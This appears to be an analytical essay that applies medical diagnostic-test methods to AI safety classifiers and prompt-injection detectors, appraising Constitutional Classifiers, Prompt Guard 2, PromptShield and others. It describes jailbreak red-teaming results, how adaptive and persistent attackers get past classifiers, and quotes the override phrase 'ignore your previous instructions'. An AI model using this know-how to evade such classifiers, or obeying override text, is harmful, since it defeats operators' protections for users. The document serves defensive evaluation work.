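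The public demonstration comes closest to a human test of a later version. For a week, Anthropic invited anyone to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic called borderline universal. The 339 jailbreakers in the table are the participants, out of 13,960, who passed at least one level.

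These results do not show that the later version was weaker. If the two systems were equally hard to break per hour of effort, a single universal jailbreak would turn up in the demonstration rather than the earlier test a little under half the time. Participants in the demonstration could also check their answers with an automated grader while working, whereas those in the first test usually got feedback once. Without a refusal rate for the demonstration system, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much robustness it traded for usability.

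Anthropic describes the 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals as not statistically significant in its sample of 5,000 conversations, apparently because it treated the rates with and without classifiers as separate samples. But adding classifiers to the same model outputs can only add refusals, so the rise amounts to about 19 refusals added and none removed. The 95% interval is then roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points, which excludes zero.

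The average also hides large differences between users. On real chemistry conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers blocked another 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level one. A chemist would have a much worse experience than the typical Claude.ai user. The later paper on Constitutional Classifiers++ made the trade-off easier to judge by giving both a red-teaming result and a refusal rate for each system.

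### Comparing classifiers at the same false positive rate

The diagnostic odds ratio can't replace the two error rates. In Fomin's study, ProtectAI v2 caught 8.0% of planted injections with a false positive rate of 4.2%, which gives an odds ratio of about 2. Deepset v2 caught nearly all of them with a false positive rate of 82.4%, which gives an odds ratio of over 200. A reader who saw only the odds ratios would choose Deepset v2. But if one input in 1,000 were an attack, only about one in 820 of Deepset v2's flags would be real, which is hardly better than picking inputs at random.

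Comparing detectors at their default thresholds can even reverse their order. Fomin compared Prompt Guard 2 with a linear probe, first at the probe's default threshold and then at one that gave both the same false positive rate:

| Classifier | Planted injections detected | Jailbreaks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | 48.5% | 0.4% |
| Probe, default threshold | 66.7% | 71.2% | 6.8% |
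| Probe, matched threshold | 20.5% | 20.4% | 0.4% |

The paper's table shows that Prompt Guard 2 detects more planted injections than the probe at matched false positive rates, which contradicts the paper's list of contributions. The probe looks much better only when it raises more false alarms than Prompt Guard 2. It still detects more of these attacks than LlamaGuard when both flag 3.0% of benign inputs.

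A language model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" has no score to set a threshold on. Its prompt does part of the same job, as the four prompts that Fomin gave to Llama-3.1-8B show:

| Prompt | Planted injections detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names planted injections as the target | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
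| Tells the model it is a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The second prompt beats the first on both rates, so rewording a prompt can improve a judge as well as change how strict it is. With the prompt that had a 93% detection rate, the model also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA, so it would be nearly useless for an email assistant. An evaluation that reported only detection rates would have ranked that prompt first by a wide margin.

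### Choosing the threshold on the test data

QUADAS-3 has reviewers check whether researchers fixed the threshold in advance. Researchers who choose it after seeing the results tend to pick one that suits their sample, which makes the test look more accurate than it is.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this effect in real patient data. They treated 44,503 people from 100 studies of a depression questionnaire as one whole population, in which a cutoff of 8 gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes, picked the best cutoff in each sample, and compared its accuracy there with the accuracy of a cutoff of 8 in the population.

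| People in each sample | Of these, with depression (approximate) | Average overstatement of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.4 points |
| 200 | 20 | 4.9 points |
| 500 | 50 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.8 points |

Even with 1,000 people in each sample, only a third of the samples led to the correct cutoff. Specificity stayed within one percentage point of the true value at every sample size, probably because nine-tenths of the people did not have depression, so specificity varied much less by chance than sensitivity did.

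Classifier developers more often set a limit on false positives and accept whatever detection rate follows. The threshold then depends on which benign inputs happen to be in the sample. Suppose a developer has 1,000 of them and lowers the threshold as far as possible while allowing one false alarm. The measured false positive rate is 0.1%. But the threshold sits at the second-highest benign score, so the expected false positive rate on new inputs of the same kind is 2/1,001, or about 0.2%. The actual rate could easily be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.6%. With 10,000 benign inputs and ten false alarms allowed, the expected rate is 0.11%, so the problem mostly disappears with enough data.

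The usual remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of data, fix it, and measure both error rates on another. Jacob and colleagues set their thresholds on the evaluation data and write that they should have used the validation data instead. They set thresholds this way for every detector they compared, which at least makes the comparison fairer.

For the chemical-weapons system, Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds and tested them on separate data for false positives, but not for detection. They capped false positives on two public collections of prompts and then measured refusals on Claude.ai traffic. But they chose the thresholds that detected the most attacks in their own jailbreak dataset, which also supplied the attacks for the final test. With only two thresholds and thousands of attacks, this reuse probably inflated the measured detection rate only slightly.

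It can be hard to tell from a paper which data were used to choose the threshold. Goehausen and Sousa criticise other vendors for tuning a separate threshold on each benchmark, and use one threshold for all 16 of their own benchmarks. They write in one place that they chose it on data kept apart from the test folds, but in another they describe searching the test-fold predictions for the best threshold with a false positive rate of at most 1%. The difference may not matter much with 12,111 samples, but a reader can't tell which method produced the headline result. They do acknowledge "double-dipping" in their comparisons with competitors, where they re-tuned the threshold on each dataset to match the competitor's false positive rate.

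Tuning a threshold for each benchmark can change the results a lot. The best threshold for Fomin's probe ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another, and using 0.5 instead of the best threshold lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA. A company that screens emails, code and chat with one threshold will not get the best result on each.

### Testing at very low false positive rates

Jacob and colleagues argue that a detector screening everything sent to a provider's models needs an extremely low false positive rate, and they doubt that any provider would want one that wrongly blocked 3% of harmless inputs. Much of the traffic is ordinary chat, where nearly every flag is a false alarm because people are unlikely to plant an injection against themselves. They therefore built a benchmark with both chat messages and the structured inputs that applications send, and measured detection at four fixed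 false positive rates. Their detector, PromptShield, is a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters.

| Detector | Area under the ROC curve | Detection at 1% | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptShield | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

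PromptShield has a nearly perfect area under the ROC curve, 0.998, but it misses more than half of attacks when it may flag only one harmless input in 2,000, a false positive rate of 0.05%. The area averages detection over all false positive rates, including ones that no provider would accept. PromptGuard has a larger area than InjecGuard but detects fewer attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The order can also change among low rates. PromptGuard detects more attacks than InjecGuard at 0.1%, but fewer at 0.05%.

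The last zero for ProtectAI v2 is a detection rate that the paper enters as zero because no usable threshold gave a false positive rate that low. This can happen when many benign inputs share the highest score, because any threshold that flags one of them flags them all.

PromptShield's large lead partly reflects its training, because its training and test sets use the same four templates for planting an instruction, though with different documents and linking phrases. The other detectors did not have that advantage. The strictest column is also imprecise, because a false positive rate of 0.05% on a test of about 24,000 inputs corresponds to at most 12 false alarms.

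The right training data also depends on where the detector will run. When Jacob and colleagues left chat messages out of the training set, the detector raised more false alarms on chat but caught more attacks on application data. At the strictest threshold they set on application data, it detected 70.9% of attacks, compared with 53.7% for the version trained on both. A developer who screens only an application's own inputs might prefer the version trained without chat, even though it would look worse on a single figure for the whole benchmark.

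### What a flag means when attacks are rare

The case for such low false positive rates comes from the formula for positive predictive value. A classifier with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% gives these results at different levels of prevalence:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Positive predictive value | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 0.01 |
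| 1 in 10 | 91% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 105 |

The top row is typical of a benchmark, and the bottom row may be closer to what an operator sees. If one input in 10,000 is an attack and the detection rate stays at 95%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095% for half the flags to be real. To show that a classifier had a rate that low, an evaluator would need to test it on over 31,000 benign inputs without a single false alarm.

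In practice, a stricter threshold costs detections. If PromptShield screened a million inputs containing 100 attacks, and its benchmark rates held, the operator could choose between these outcomes:

| False positive rate | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 88 | 12 | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 65 | 35 | 1,000 | 6.1% |
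| 0.05% | 48 | 52 | 500 | 8.7% |

The right choice among these depends on what a flag does. If it stops an agent and interrupts its user, 9,999 false alarms may be intolerable. If it only sends the input to a second classifier that uses more compute, the first row could be a good choice, as doctors accept many false positives from a cheap screening test when a better test follows.

Published measurements of how often real traffic contains attacks seem to be scarce. Jacob and colleagues call attacks very rare but give no figure. A classifier's flag rate can set an upper limit on prevalence, because the attacks it catches can't outnumber its flags. If it flags a share *F* of traffic and detects a share *d* of attacks, the prevalence is at most *F*/*d*. Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged 0.05% of production traffic. If it detected at least half of the attacks it was designed to catch, they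 made up no more than one exchange in 1,000. If it detected only 5%, they could have made up as many as one in 100. This limit covers only attempts to get help with weapons, and prompt injections in email could be more or less common.

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* documents a guardrail that checks an agent's tool calls against the user's request, and it shows how a balanced test set can mislead. OpenAI tested the guardrail on 1,000 synthetic agent conversations, half of which contained a problem, such as a bank transfer when the user had asked about the weather. The documentation reports a precision (positive predictive value) of 1.000 at a detection rate of 95% for the default model, GPT-4.1 mini.

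The classifier raised no false alarms among 500 benign conversations, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, its precision would then be 1.6%. The documentation states the test set's 50% prevalence, so a careful reader can work this out. It also reports a 98.6% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, which is more useful because it doesn't depend on prevalence. At that setting, with one attack in 10,000 conversations, about 1% of flags would be real attacks.

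The smallest model in the comparison, GPT-4.1 nano, has an area under the curve of 0.943 but a detection rate of 0.000 at a 1% false positive rate. It probably gave its highest confidence score to more than five of the 500 benign conversations, so any threshold that flagged anything had a false positive rate above 1%. At a detection rate of 95%, its precision of 0.695 implies that it flagged about 42% of benign conversations.

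A developer who installs the guardrail has to set a confidence threshold, and the example configuration uses 0.7. The published table doesn't include either error rate at 0.7. Its figures come from whichever threshold produced the stated detection rate or false positive rate on the test data, so the developer can't tell from them what error rates to expect with the example configuration.

### Outputs that are neither a flag nor a pass

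Unreadable verdicts, which Young counted as errors, affect both error rates. Suppose a guardrail screens 100 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs. It flags 80 of the attacks, passes 8 and gives unreadable output on 12. It flags 10 of the benign inputs, passes 960 and gives unreadable output on 30. The same outputs can produce four different pairs of error rates:

| Treatment of unreadable output | Detection rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value at 1 attack in 1,000 |
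|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as a flag | 92% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Counts as a pass | 80% | 1.0% | 7.4% |
| Excluded | 91% | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| Counts as an error on both sides | 80% | 4.0% | 2.0% |

Excluding unreadable outputs gives nearly the highest detection rate and nearly the lowest false positive rate, but no deployed system would have both rates. The same is true of Young's scoring in the last row. An evaluator should report whichever of the first two rows matches the operator's system, along with the number of unreadable outputs in each class.

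Fomin tried a fifth prompt that asked the Llama judge to reason step by step, but excluded it because the judge ran out of space before reaching a verdict and produced no readable outputs on attacks. A system would have detected 100% of those attacks if it blocked every input that led to an unreadable output, and 0% if it let those inputs through. The paper doesn't report how often outputs were unreadable on benign inputs, so neither detection rate can be paired with a false positive rate.

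The reference standard can fail in the same way. During the public demonstration of Constitutional Classifiers, the automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. If the grader refused to assess a successful jailbreak, the attempt would appear to have failed, which would make the classifiers look stronger. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results. It regraded submissions from the two participants who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

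A classifier that reads a response as the model writes it can also flag an attack too late. Sharma and colleagues report that the chemical-weapons system blocked 96.7% of about 10,000 attacks in one test, but in 117 of the blocked attacks the user would already have seen harmful content. Counting those as misses lowers the detection rate to 95.5%. In earlier red-teaming of the prototype, one report appeared to show a universal jailbreak, but the team then found that a software error was showing participants up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged the response.

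## Attackers who adapt to the classifier

A detection rate holds only for a particular mix of attacks, and attackers can change the mix in response to the classifier. This is the main limit of the medical analogy, since a tumour does not change because a hospital buys a new scanner. Someone trying to get past a safety classifier can read its documentation, try again after a refusal, work out what it flags, and tell other people what got through. An evaluator can reduce spectrum bias by copying this month's mix of attacks, but next month's may differ because of how the classifier performed this month.

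### One try, many tries and the first success

A detection rate on a fixed sample describes single attempts. An operator who faces persistent attackers also needs to know how likely one is to get through within *k* tries, and how much effort the first success takes. If the classifier detects a share *d* of attempts, and the attempts are independent,

chance of getting through within *k* tries = 1 − *d*ᵏ.

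At a detection rate of 99%, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

| Detection rate per try | Success within 10 tries | Within 100 | Within 1,000 | Tries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 7 |
| 99% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 6,932 |

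Cutting the miss rate by a factor of ten makes the attacker work about ten times as hard. On a fixed sample, the difference between 99.9% and 99.99% would be invisible without tens of thousands of attacks. (Getting past the classifier is also only part of the job, since the model behind it may still refuse.)

Real attempts are not independent, so assuming they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. If 1% of ideas always get past the classifier and the other 99% never do, an attacker who rewords a single idea 100 times has a 1% chance of success, not the 63% that independence would imply. Bans also limit the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance and the operator bans an account after its fifth flag, each account has only a 4.9% chance of getting through, although an attacker with 20 accounts still gets 100 tries.

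Learning, by contrast, raises an attacker's chance of success. If the chance per try goes from 1% to 2% after the first 50 attempts, the chance of success within 100 rises to 78%. Sharing matters even more, because once somebody publishes a working method, the next person may need only one try.

Published defences have performed far worse against attackers who adapt than against fixed attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on one model, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

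### Infections that escaped the test

Medicine does have a similar problem when germs mutate and a test no longer detects them. In 2006, chlamydia cases in the Swedish county of Halland unexpectedly fell by 25%. *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology* recounts that investigators reran samples on a test for a different gene, and 13% were positive only on that test. A new strain had lost the stretch of DNA that the Abbott and Roche tests targeted. People who carried the strain tested negative, went untreated and passed it on, which *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test* describes as a selective advantage for the strain.

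*Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden* (Herrmann, Törner and colleagues, 2008) compared counties by the test they had been using. The new strain made up 20% to 64% of cases where laboratories used Abbott or Roche tests, which missed it, and 7% to 19% where they used a third company's test, which detected it. A test that missed the strain could therefore have found at most 36% of infections in the worst-affected county, but up to 93% in the least affected. Using tests that missed the strain probably caused much of that difference. Herrmann and colleagues cite an estimate that about 8,000 cases went undetected in 2006.

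Between early 2004 and early 2006, the share of positive results fell from 7.8% to 6.7% in the Abbott and Roche counties and stayed level in the others. This fall looked like good news but was the first sign of trouble. A falling flag rate is just as ambiguous for a classifier, since it could mean fewer attacks or more attacks that get through.

Malaria parasites provide stronger evidence of selection. The most common rapid test in Africa detects one protein, and some parasites have lost the gene for it. For *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* (2021), Feleke, Reichert and colleagues enrolled 12,572 people with symptoms near Ethiopia's borders. They estimated that such tests would miss 9.7% of *P. falciparum* infections because of the lost gene (95% confidence interval 8.5% to 11.1%), with regional figures from 1.1% to 14.9%. The DNA next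 to the missing gene was nearly identical across parasites, which suggests that the change had spread recently from a single origin. Feleke and colleagues attribute the spread to the policy of testing people and treating those who test positive.

The test probably helped these parasites spread, but it did not create them. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* reports that they were already circulating in 2009, before clinics used the test widely.

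Germs also adapt slowly and without a plan. The Swedish strain took about five years to spread, while an attacker can compare several wordings in an afternoon. Anti-doping is a closer comparison in this respect, because athletes know a test is coming and some plan around it. Sports authorities respond partly by storing samples and retesting them years later with better methods. A company with permission to keep traffic could similarly run each new classifier on old exchanges to look for attacks that earlier versions missed.

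### What regulators required

Under the World Health Organization's threshold, a country should change its malaria test when genes missing from the parasite cause more than 5% of cases to test negative. Eritrea withdrew its tests in mid-2016 because of much higher rates in small samples. *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum* reports parasites that the tests could not detect in 21 of 26 patients at one hospital and 10 of 24 at another. For the next six months, clinics without microscopes had to treat people for malaria without a test.

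Undetectable parasites did not disappear afterwards. In *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes*, Mihreteab, Anderson and colleagues (2021) found that 9.4% of samples from 2019 lacked the main gene. The apparent steep fall may partly reflect where the samples came from, since the survey got none from the two original hospitals. In one zone with earlier data, the share had fallen only from 10.8% to 6.4%.

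A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) order in the Federal Register (2017) requires makers of rapid influenza tests to test their products every year against current strains, and again in an emergency. The FDA issued the order because some of these tests had performed considerably worse in the field than in the studies their makers submitted. The FDA works with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to make a shared panel of strains available, so companies don't each choose their own.

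For COVID-19 tests, FDA added numerical thresholds in its *Policy for Evaluating Impact of Viral Mutations on COVID-19 Tests* (2023). A mutation counts as significant when it appears in more than 5% of at least 2,000 recent virus sequences. Developers should also check whether mutations together could reduce a test's performance by 5% or more. FDA asks them to consider stating on the label when and where they collected the specimens used in the evaluation.

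That policy is not binding, but in September 2021 the FDA made evaluating mutations and updating labels a condition of emergency authorisation, according to its *SARS-CoV-2 Viral Mutations*. A permanent rule in the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Immunology and Microbiology Devices* (2024) requires makers of one class of test to monitor mutations continuously. They must give the FDA their evaluations within 48 hours of a request, and report immediately if a new strain affects performance.

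When the omicron variant appeared, the FDA used the system to identify three tests that it expected to miss omicron completely. Two companies modified their tests, and the third withdrew its test in April 2022. The withdrawn test looked for two targets, which should have made it safer, but both were in the same gene and omicron had mutations in both. In the same way, two classifiers trained on similar data could both miss the same attack.

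### When to retest a classifier

Annual retesting would be too slow for a classifier. Sangfor's guardrail, which Ming and colleagues describe, encountered 15 new threats in two months. On one of them, the version deployed in March had an F1 of 0.22, and the version two updates later had an F1 of 0.99. Over the same updates, F1 on six general benchmarks changed by at most 0.03, so rerunning those benchmarks alone would not have revealed the March version's weakness. This threat was a new category of harmful content, so part of the gap reflects a wider target condition rather than attackers adapting.

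Sangfor's routine for testing updates is a reasonable one to follow. The company scores each new version on the new threat and on every earlier one, and normally deploys it only if F1 reaches 0.95 on the new threat and falls by no more than 0.05 on any earlier one. An update that fixes one weakness can reopen another, so a detection rate applies only to the version tested.

The FDA's 5% trigger is harder to copy. Public databases show which virus mutations are spreading, even when a test can't detect them. Classifier operators have no equivalent unless they sample the traffic the classifier passed or run a second detector on it, as the Swedish investigators did. A share of traffic can also be the wrong measure. If a single detailed answer about a weapon would be a disaster, one confirmed bypass should trigger a retest.

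### Describing the attackers

STARD has authors describe the patients and the test, but it has no items for an opponent. A classifier evaluation needs some. Here is how an invented evaluation might fill them in:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Testers had read the content policy but knew nothing about the training data |
| Access | They could see whether the system blocked a prompt, but not its score |
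| Budget | Ten people, up to 40 hours each, with unlimited queries |
| Incentive | $10,000 for each tester who got through |
| Stopping rule | Each tester stopped at the first success or after 40 hours |
| Date | 1 to 28 September 2026 |
| Classifier version | Version 3.1, threshold 0.8 |
| Trigger for retesting | Any new version or threshold, or one confirmed bypass in use |

Each of the first five can change the result without any change to the classifier. A tester who sees scores can tell which attempts came close, and so learns more from each attempt than one who sees only refusals. The stopping rule mattered in Anthropic's week-long public demonstration of Constitutional Classifiers. If the demonstration had ended on day five, Anthropic would have had no completely successful attack to report.

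The stopping rule also affects the estimate of effort. Suppose four of the ten testers get past the classifier, after 10, 15, 20 and 35 hours, and the other six stop at 40 hours without success. The four who succeeded took 20 hours on average, but that figure leaves out the 240 hours the other six spent. Dividing all 320 hours by the four successes gives one success per 80 hours. Medical researchers make the same correction when they count events per person-year, including time from patients who stay well. The calculation assumes a constant chance of success per hour, which wouldn't hold if testers improved with practice, so the report should also give each tester's time.

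If no attack succeeds, the evaluator has to ask whether the attacks were too weak. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a defence against prompt injection, reports trying an automated attack that is supposed to improve by learning from its results, but the attack got no signal to learn from. The paper rightly does not count this in the defence's favour, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". It claims robustness only against attacks chosen without reference to the defended model.

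### Why fixed samples still matter

Many attackers copy a prompt from a forum, try it once or twice and give up. Suppose 1,000 people attack a chatbot, of whom 950 try one known attack and 50 keep going until they succeed. A classifier that detects 80% of known attacks lets through 190 of the first group and all 50 of the second, or 240 people. One that detects 99% lets through about 60 people, which is three-quarters fewer, even though it stops none of the persistent attackers.

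There is some evidence that real attacks resemble published ones. Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on a single month's data, and it lost accuracy only slowly, though their sample favoured popular prompts. Ming and colleagues tested the final version of Sangfor's classifier on attacks reproduced from three published methods, which they had not used for training, and F1 was between 0.92 and 0.97. The Sangfor result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company's staff take some of their new threats from published papers.

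Classifiers still fail on some known attacks too, as Young's results on old public jailbreaks show. Testing on a fixed sample reveals such failures with little effort and lets evaluators compare classifiers on identical inputs.

How much the fixed-sample rate matters depends on the harm. For spam or abusive text, damage adds up over many users, so stopping 950 casual attackers prevents most of it. For help with a biological weapon, the 50 persistent attackers matter far more, and the effort needed for a first success is the better measure. Fomin treats testing on unfamiliar datasets and testing against adaptive attackers as complementary checks to run before deployment, since a classifier can pass either one and fail the other.

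## Judging a published evaluation: Prompt Guard 2

Developers choosing a safety classifier usually have little to go on except the figures its maker publishes. QUADAS-3 can help readers judge those figures. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a useful example because its detection rates were much lower in an outside test than in Meta's own. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents Prompt Guard 2 as one of three guardrails for AI agents in a framework that Meta runs in production.

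Prompt Guard 2 labels text as benign or malicious and comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* gives these results on a private benchmark of jailbreaks:

| Model | Area under the ROC curve, English | Detection rate at 1% false positives, English | Area under the ROC curve, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 |
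| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 0.995 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 |

Meta deserves credit for reporting the false positive rate with each detection rate, and for publishing its earlier model's poor result. Prompt Guard 1 missed nearly four-fifths of attacks despite an area under the ROC curve of 0.987. Jacob and colleagues also found that Prompt Guard 1 performed poorly at this false positive rate.

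The estimate to appraise is the 97.5% for the larger model on English prompts.

### The question and the ideal trial

Suppose the reader is building an English-language email agent and wants to know what share of attacks, and what share of harmless inputs, the 86M model would flag at a threshold fixed in advance. An attack here is any text meant to make the agent act against its user or operator, or give help it should refuse.

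The ideal trial is the one described earlier for an injection filter, which uses blind labels for a random sample of live traffic. Here, the sample would also include users' own messages.

Meta instead assembled attacks and benign inputs from datasets it had not used for training, and ran each model on them. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a news summary of the LlamaFirewall paper, Meta tuned the threshold to a 1% false positive rate, at which the model detected 97.5% of the attacks. A flow diagram would have a number at each of these steps. The model card has none, so a reader can't tell how many inputs Meta started with or whether it dropped any.

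### The four domains

*QUADAS-3* has reviewers answer short factual questions, called signalling questions, to support their rating of each domain. The questions below adapt the tool's concerns to a classifier, and the answers come mainly from the model card.

| Domain | Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Did Meta take a random or consecutive sample of real traffic? | Probably no | It built the benchmark from datasets |
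| Participants | Did attacks and benign inputs come through a single gate? | Probably no | It describes unseen attack types and benign distributions separately |
| Index test | Did Meta keep test data apart from training data? | Probably yes | It used different datasets, but mentions no search for copies |
| Index test | Did Meta fix the threshold in advance? | Probably no | It tuned the threshold to reach 1% false positives |
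| Target condition | Did Meta define an attack? | Yes | An explicit attempt to override earlier instructions |
| Target condition | Did the benchmark's labels follow that definition? | No information | The card doesn't say who labelled the inputs, or how |
| Analysis | Did every input count towards the result? | No information | The card gives no counts or exclusions |
| Analysis | Is the false positive rate per prompt or per segment? | No information | The model reads at most 512 tokens at a time |

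The participants domain has a high risk of bias. A collection of datasets can easily contain a higher share of blunt attacks than real traffic does, although Meta describes the benchmark as a test in realistic settings. On the QUADAS-2 form, which *Diagnostic accuracy of skin-prick testing for allergic rhinitis* reproduces, reviewers also describe the patients' previous tests and the setting. The card covers neither of the equivalents for prompts, which would be whether they had already got past another filter or a model's own refusals, and where they came from.

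For the index test, using different datasets for training and testing is a strength, and better than the random splits that Fomin criticised. The datasets can still overlap, because popular jailbreaks get copied from one collection to another. How much the threshold tuning inflated the result depends on the number of benign inputs, which the card doesn't give.

The card also omits the threshold. Its example code picks the label with the higher score, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5, so a developer who copies the code may get rates quite different from 97.5% and 1%.

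Another possible problem is that Meta used the benchmark during development. Meta credits the jump from 21.2% to 97.5% to a new loss function, the quantity that training minimises. But the training data and the way the model splits text into tokens also changed, and the table has no version of the new model without the new loss function. If the team compared such versions on this benchmark, the benchmark helped to choose the model it was later used to evaluate. A reviewer can't rate the index test domain as low risk of bias without knowing whether this happened.

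Meta's definition of an attack is unusually clear. It covers any explicit attempt to override instructions, whether or not the prompt is harmful or likely to work. Meta says it dropped a separate label for injections because that objective was "too broad to be useful". However, if the benchmark kept the labels of its source datasets, some of its "attacks" may not meet Meta's definition.

In the analysis domain, the choice of unit matters most for long documents. If the 1% false-positive rate applies to each 512-token segment and errors are independent, the model would wrongly flag about 10% of harmless documents that are ten segments long.

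Without the counts, readers also can't tell how precise the estimate is. A detection rate of 97.5% would have a 95% confidence interval of 94.3% to 99.2% if it came from 195 detections out of 200, but 96.7% to 98.1% if it came from 1,950 out of 2,000.

### Judgments on bias and applicability

The overall risk of bias is high, because one high-risk domain is enough to make it so. The bias probably inflates the detection rate, but the card doesn't contain enough information to estimate by how much. If the exaggeration matched the threefold average for medical studies with separate cases and controls, the true rate would be about 93%, which would still be good.

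Applicability is the bigger problem for the developer of the email agent. The headline result comes from a test of direct jailbreaks, but the developer's main worry is instructions planted in emails. Meta's *PromptGuard 2*, a documentation page, says the model covers attacks that arrive through tool outputs only when they use explicit jailbreak techniques. An email that asks the assistant to forward the last ten messages uses no such technique.

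Concern about applicability is therefore high for this reader. It would be lower for someone running an English-language chatbot who wants to catch messages like "ignore your previous instructions". Meta's developer page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, recommends fine-tuning the model on data from the application, which is sensible in both cases.

### Meta's test on simulated agents

Meta published a second estimate that is closer to the email agent's situation. It ran Prompt Guard 2 and its competitors on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated agent tasks, and compared them at thresholds that each reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%. The 86M model had an attack prevention rate of 81.2%, compared with 22.2% for ProtectAI's detector and 13.5% for Deepset's.

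*Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that 17.6% of attacks succeeded with no defence and 3.3% succeeded with Prompt Guard 2. That is a fall of 81%, so the prevention rate appears to be the share of otherwise successful attacks that the detector stopped. A detection rate would be the share of all attacks that it flagged, including the majority that would have failed anyway. That share could be as low as 14%, if the detector flagged only attacks that would have worked, or as high as 97%, if it missed only the attacks that succeeded.

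An agent's developer may well care more about prevention than detection, and comparing every detector at the same loss of utility is fair. But the result depends on the agents, since a model that followed more injections would expose more of the detector's misses. AgentDojo is also public, and the card doesn't list the open-source datasets used in training, so a reader can't rule out overlap.

### A much lower independent result

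Fomin ran the 86M model on public datasets, grouped by type of attack. The counts are approximate and leave out InjecAgent, which Fomin did not run on this model:

| Inputs | Number | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 920 | 36.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 3,030 | 48.5% |
| Injections planted in data | 24,300 | 37.3% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 10,114 | 100.0% |
| Benign inputs | 40,900 | 0.4% |

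Chance can't explain the fall from 97.5% to 48.5%, since the margin of error on 3,030 jailbreaks is about two points. The medical average is also far too small to explain it. Even after allowing for the different false positive rates, Meta's diagnostic odds ratio is about 16 times Fomin's for jailbreaks.

Part of the difference in detection comes from Fomin's stricter threshold, which gave 0.4% false positives where Meta allowed 1%. If the diagnostic odds ratio stayed the same, allowing 1% would raise detection in Fomin's run to about 70% for jailbreaks and 60% for planted injections. These estimates are probably too high, because the same calculation for Fomin's own probe, from 0.4% to 3% false positives, predicts a jailbreak detection rate of 66%, and the measured rate was 55.6%. The threshold could plausibly account for up to 20 points of the 49-point difference.

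**Target condition.** One of Fomin's example jailbreaks is a story about two bots, one of which wants to learn how to make botulinum toxin. The part Fomin prints contains no instruction to ignore anything, so it would be benign by Meta's definition. Suppose Prompt Guard 2 flags 97.5% of prompts with an explicit override and 0.4% of all others. If about half of Fomin's jailbreaks contained an override, it would flag 48.5% of them, so the difference in definitions alone could explain the whole gap.

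But the model doesn't follow Meta's definition that closely. It flagged 36.7% of plain harmful requests, most of which presumably contain no override either. If it flagged jailbreaks without an override equally often, only about a fifth of Fomin's jailbreaks would need to contain one. Reviewers could settle this by applying Meta's definition to a few hundred of the prompts. That would be fairer to Meta, but the email agent would still receive the injections the model missed.

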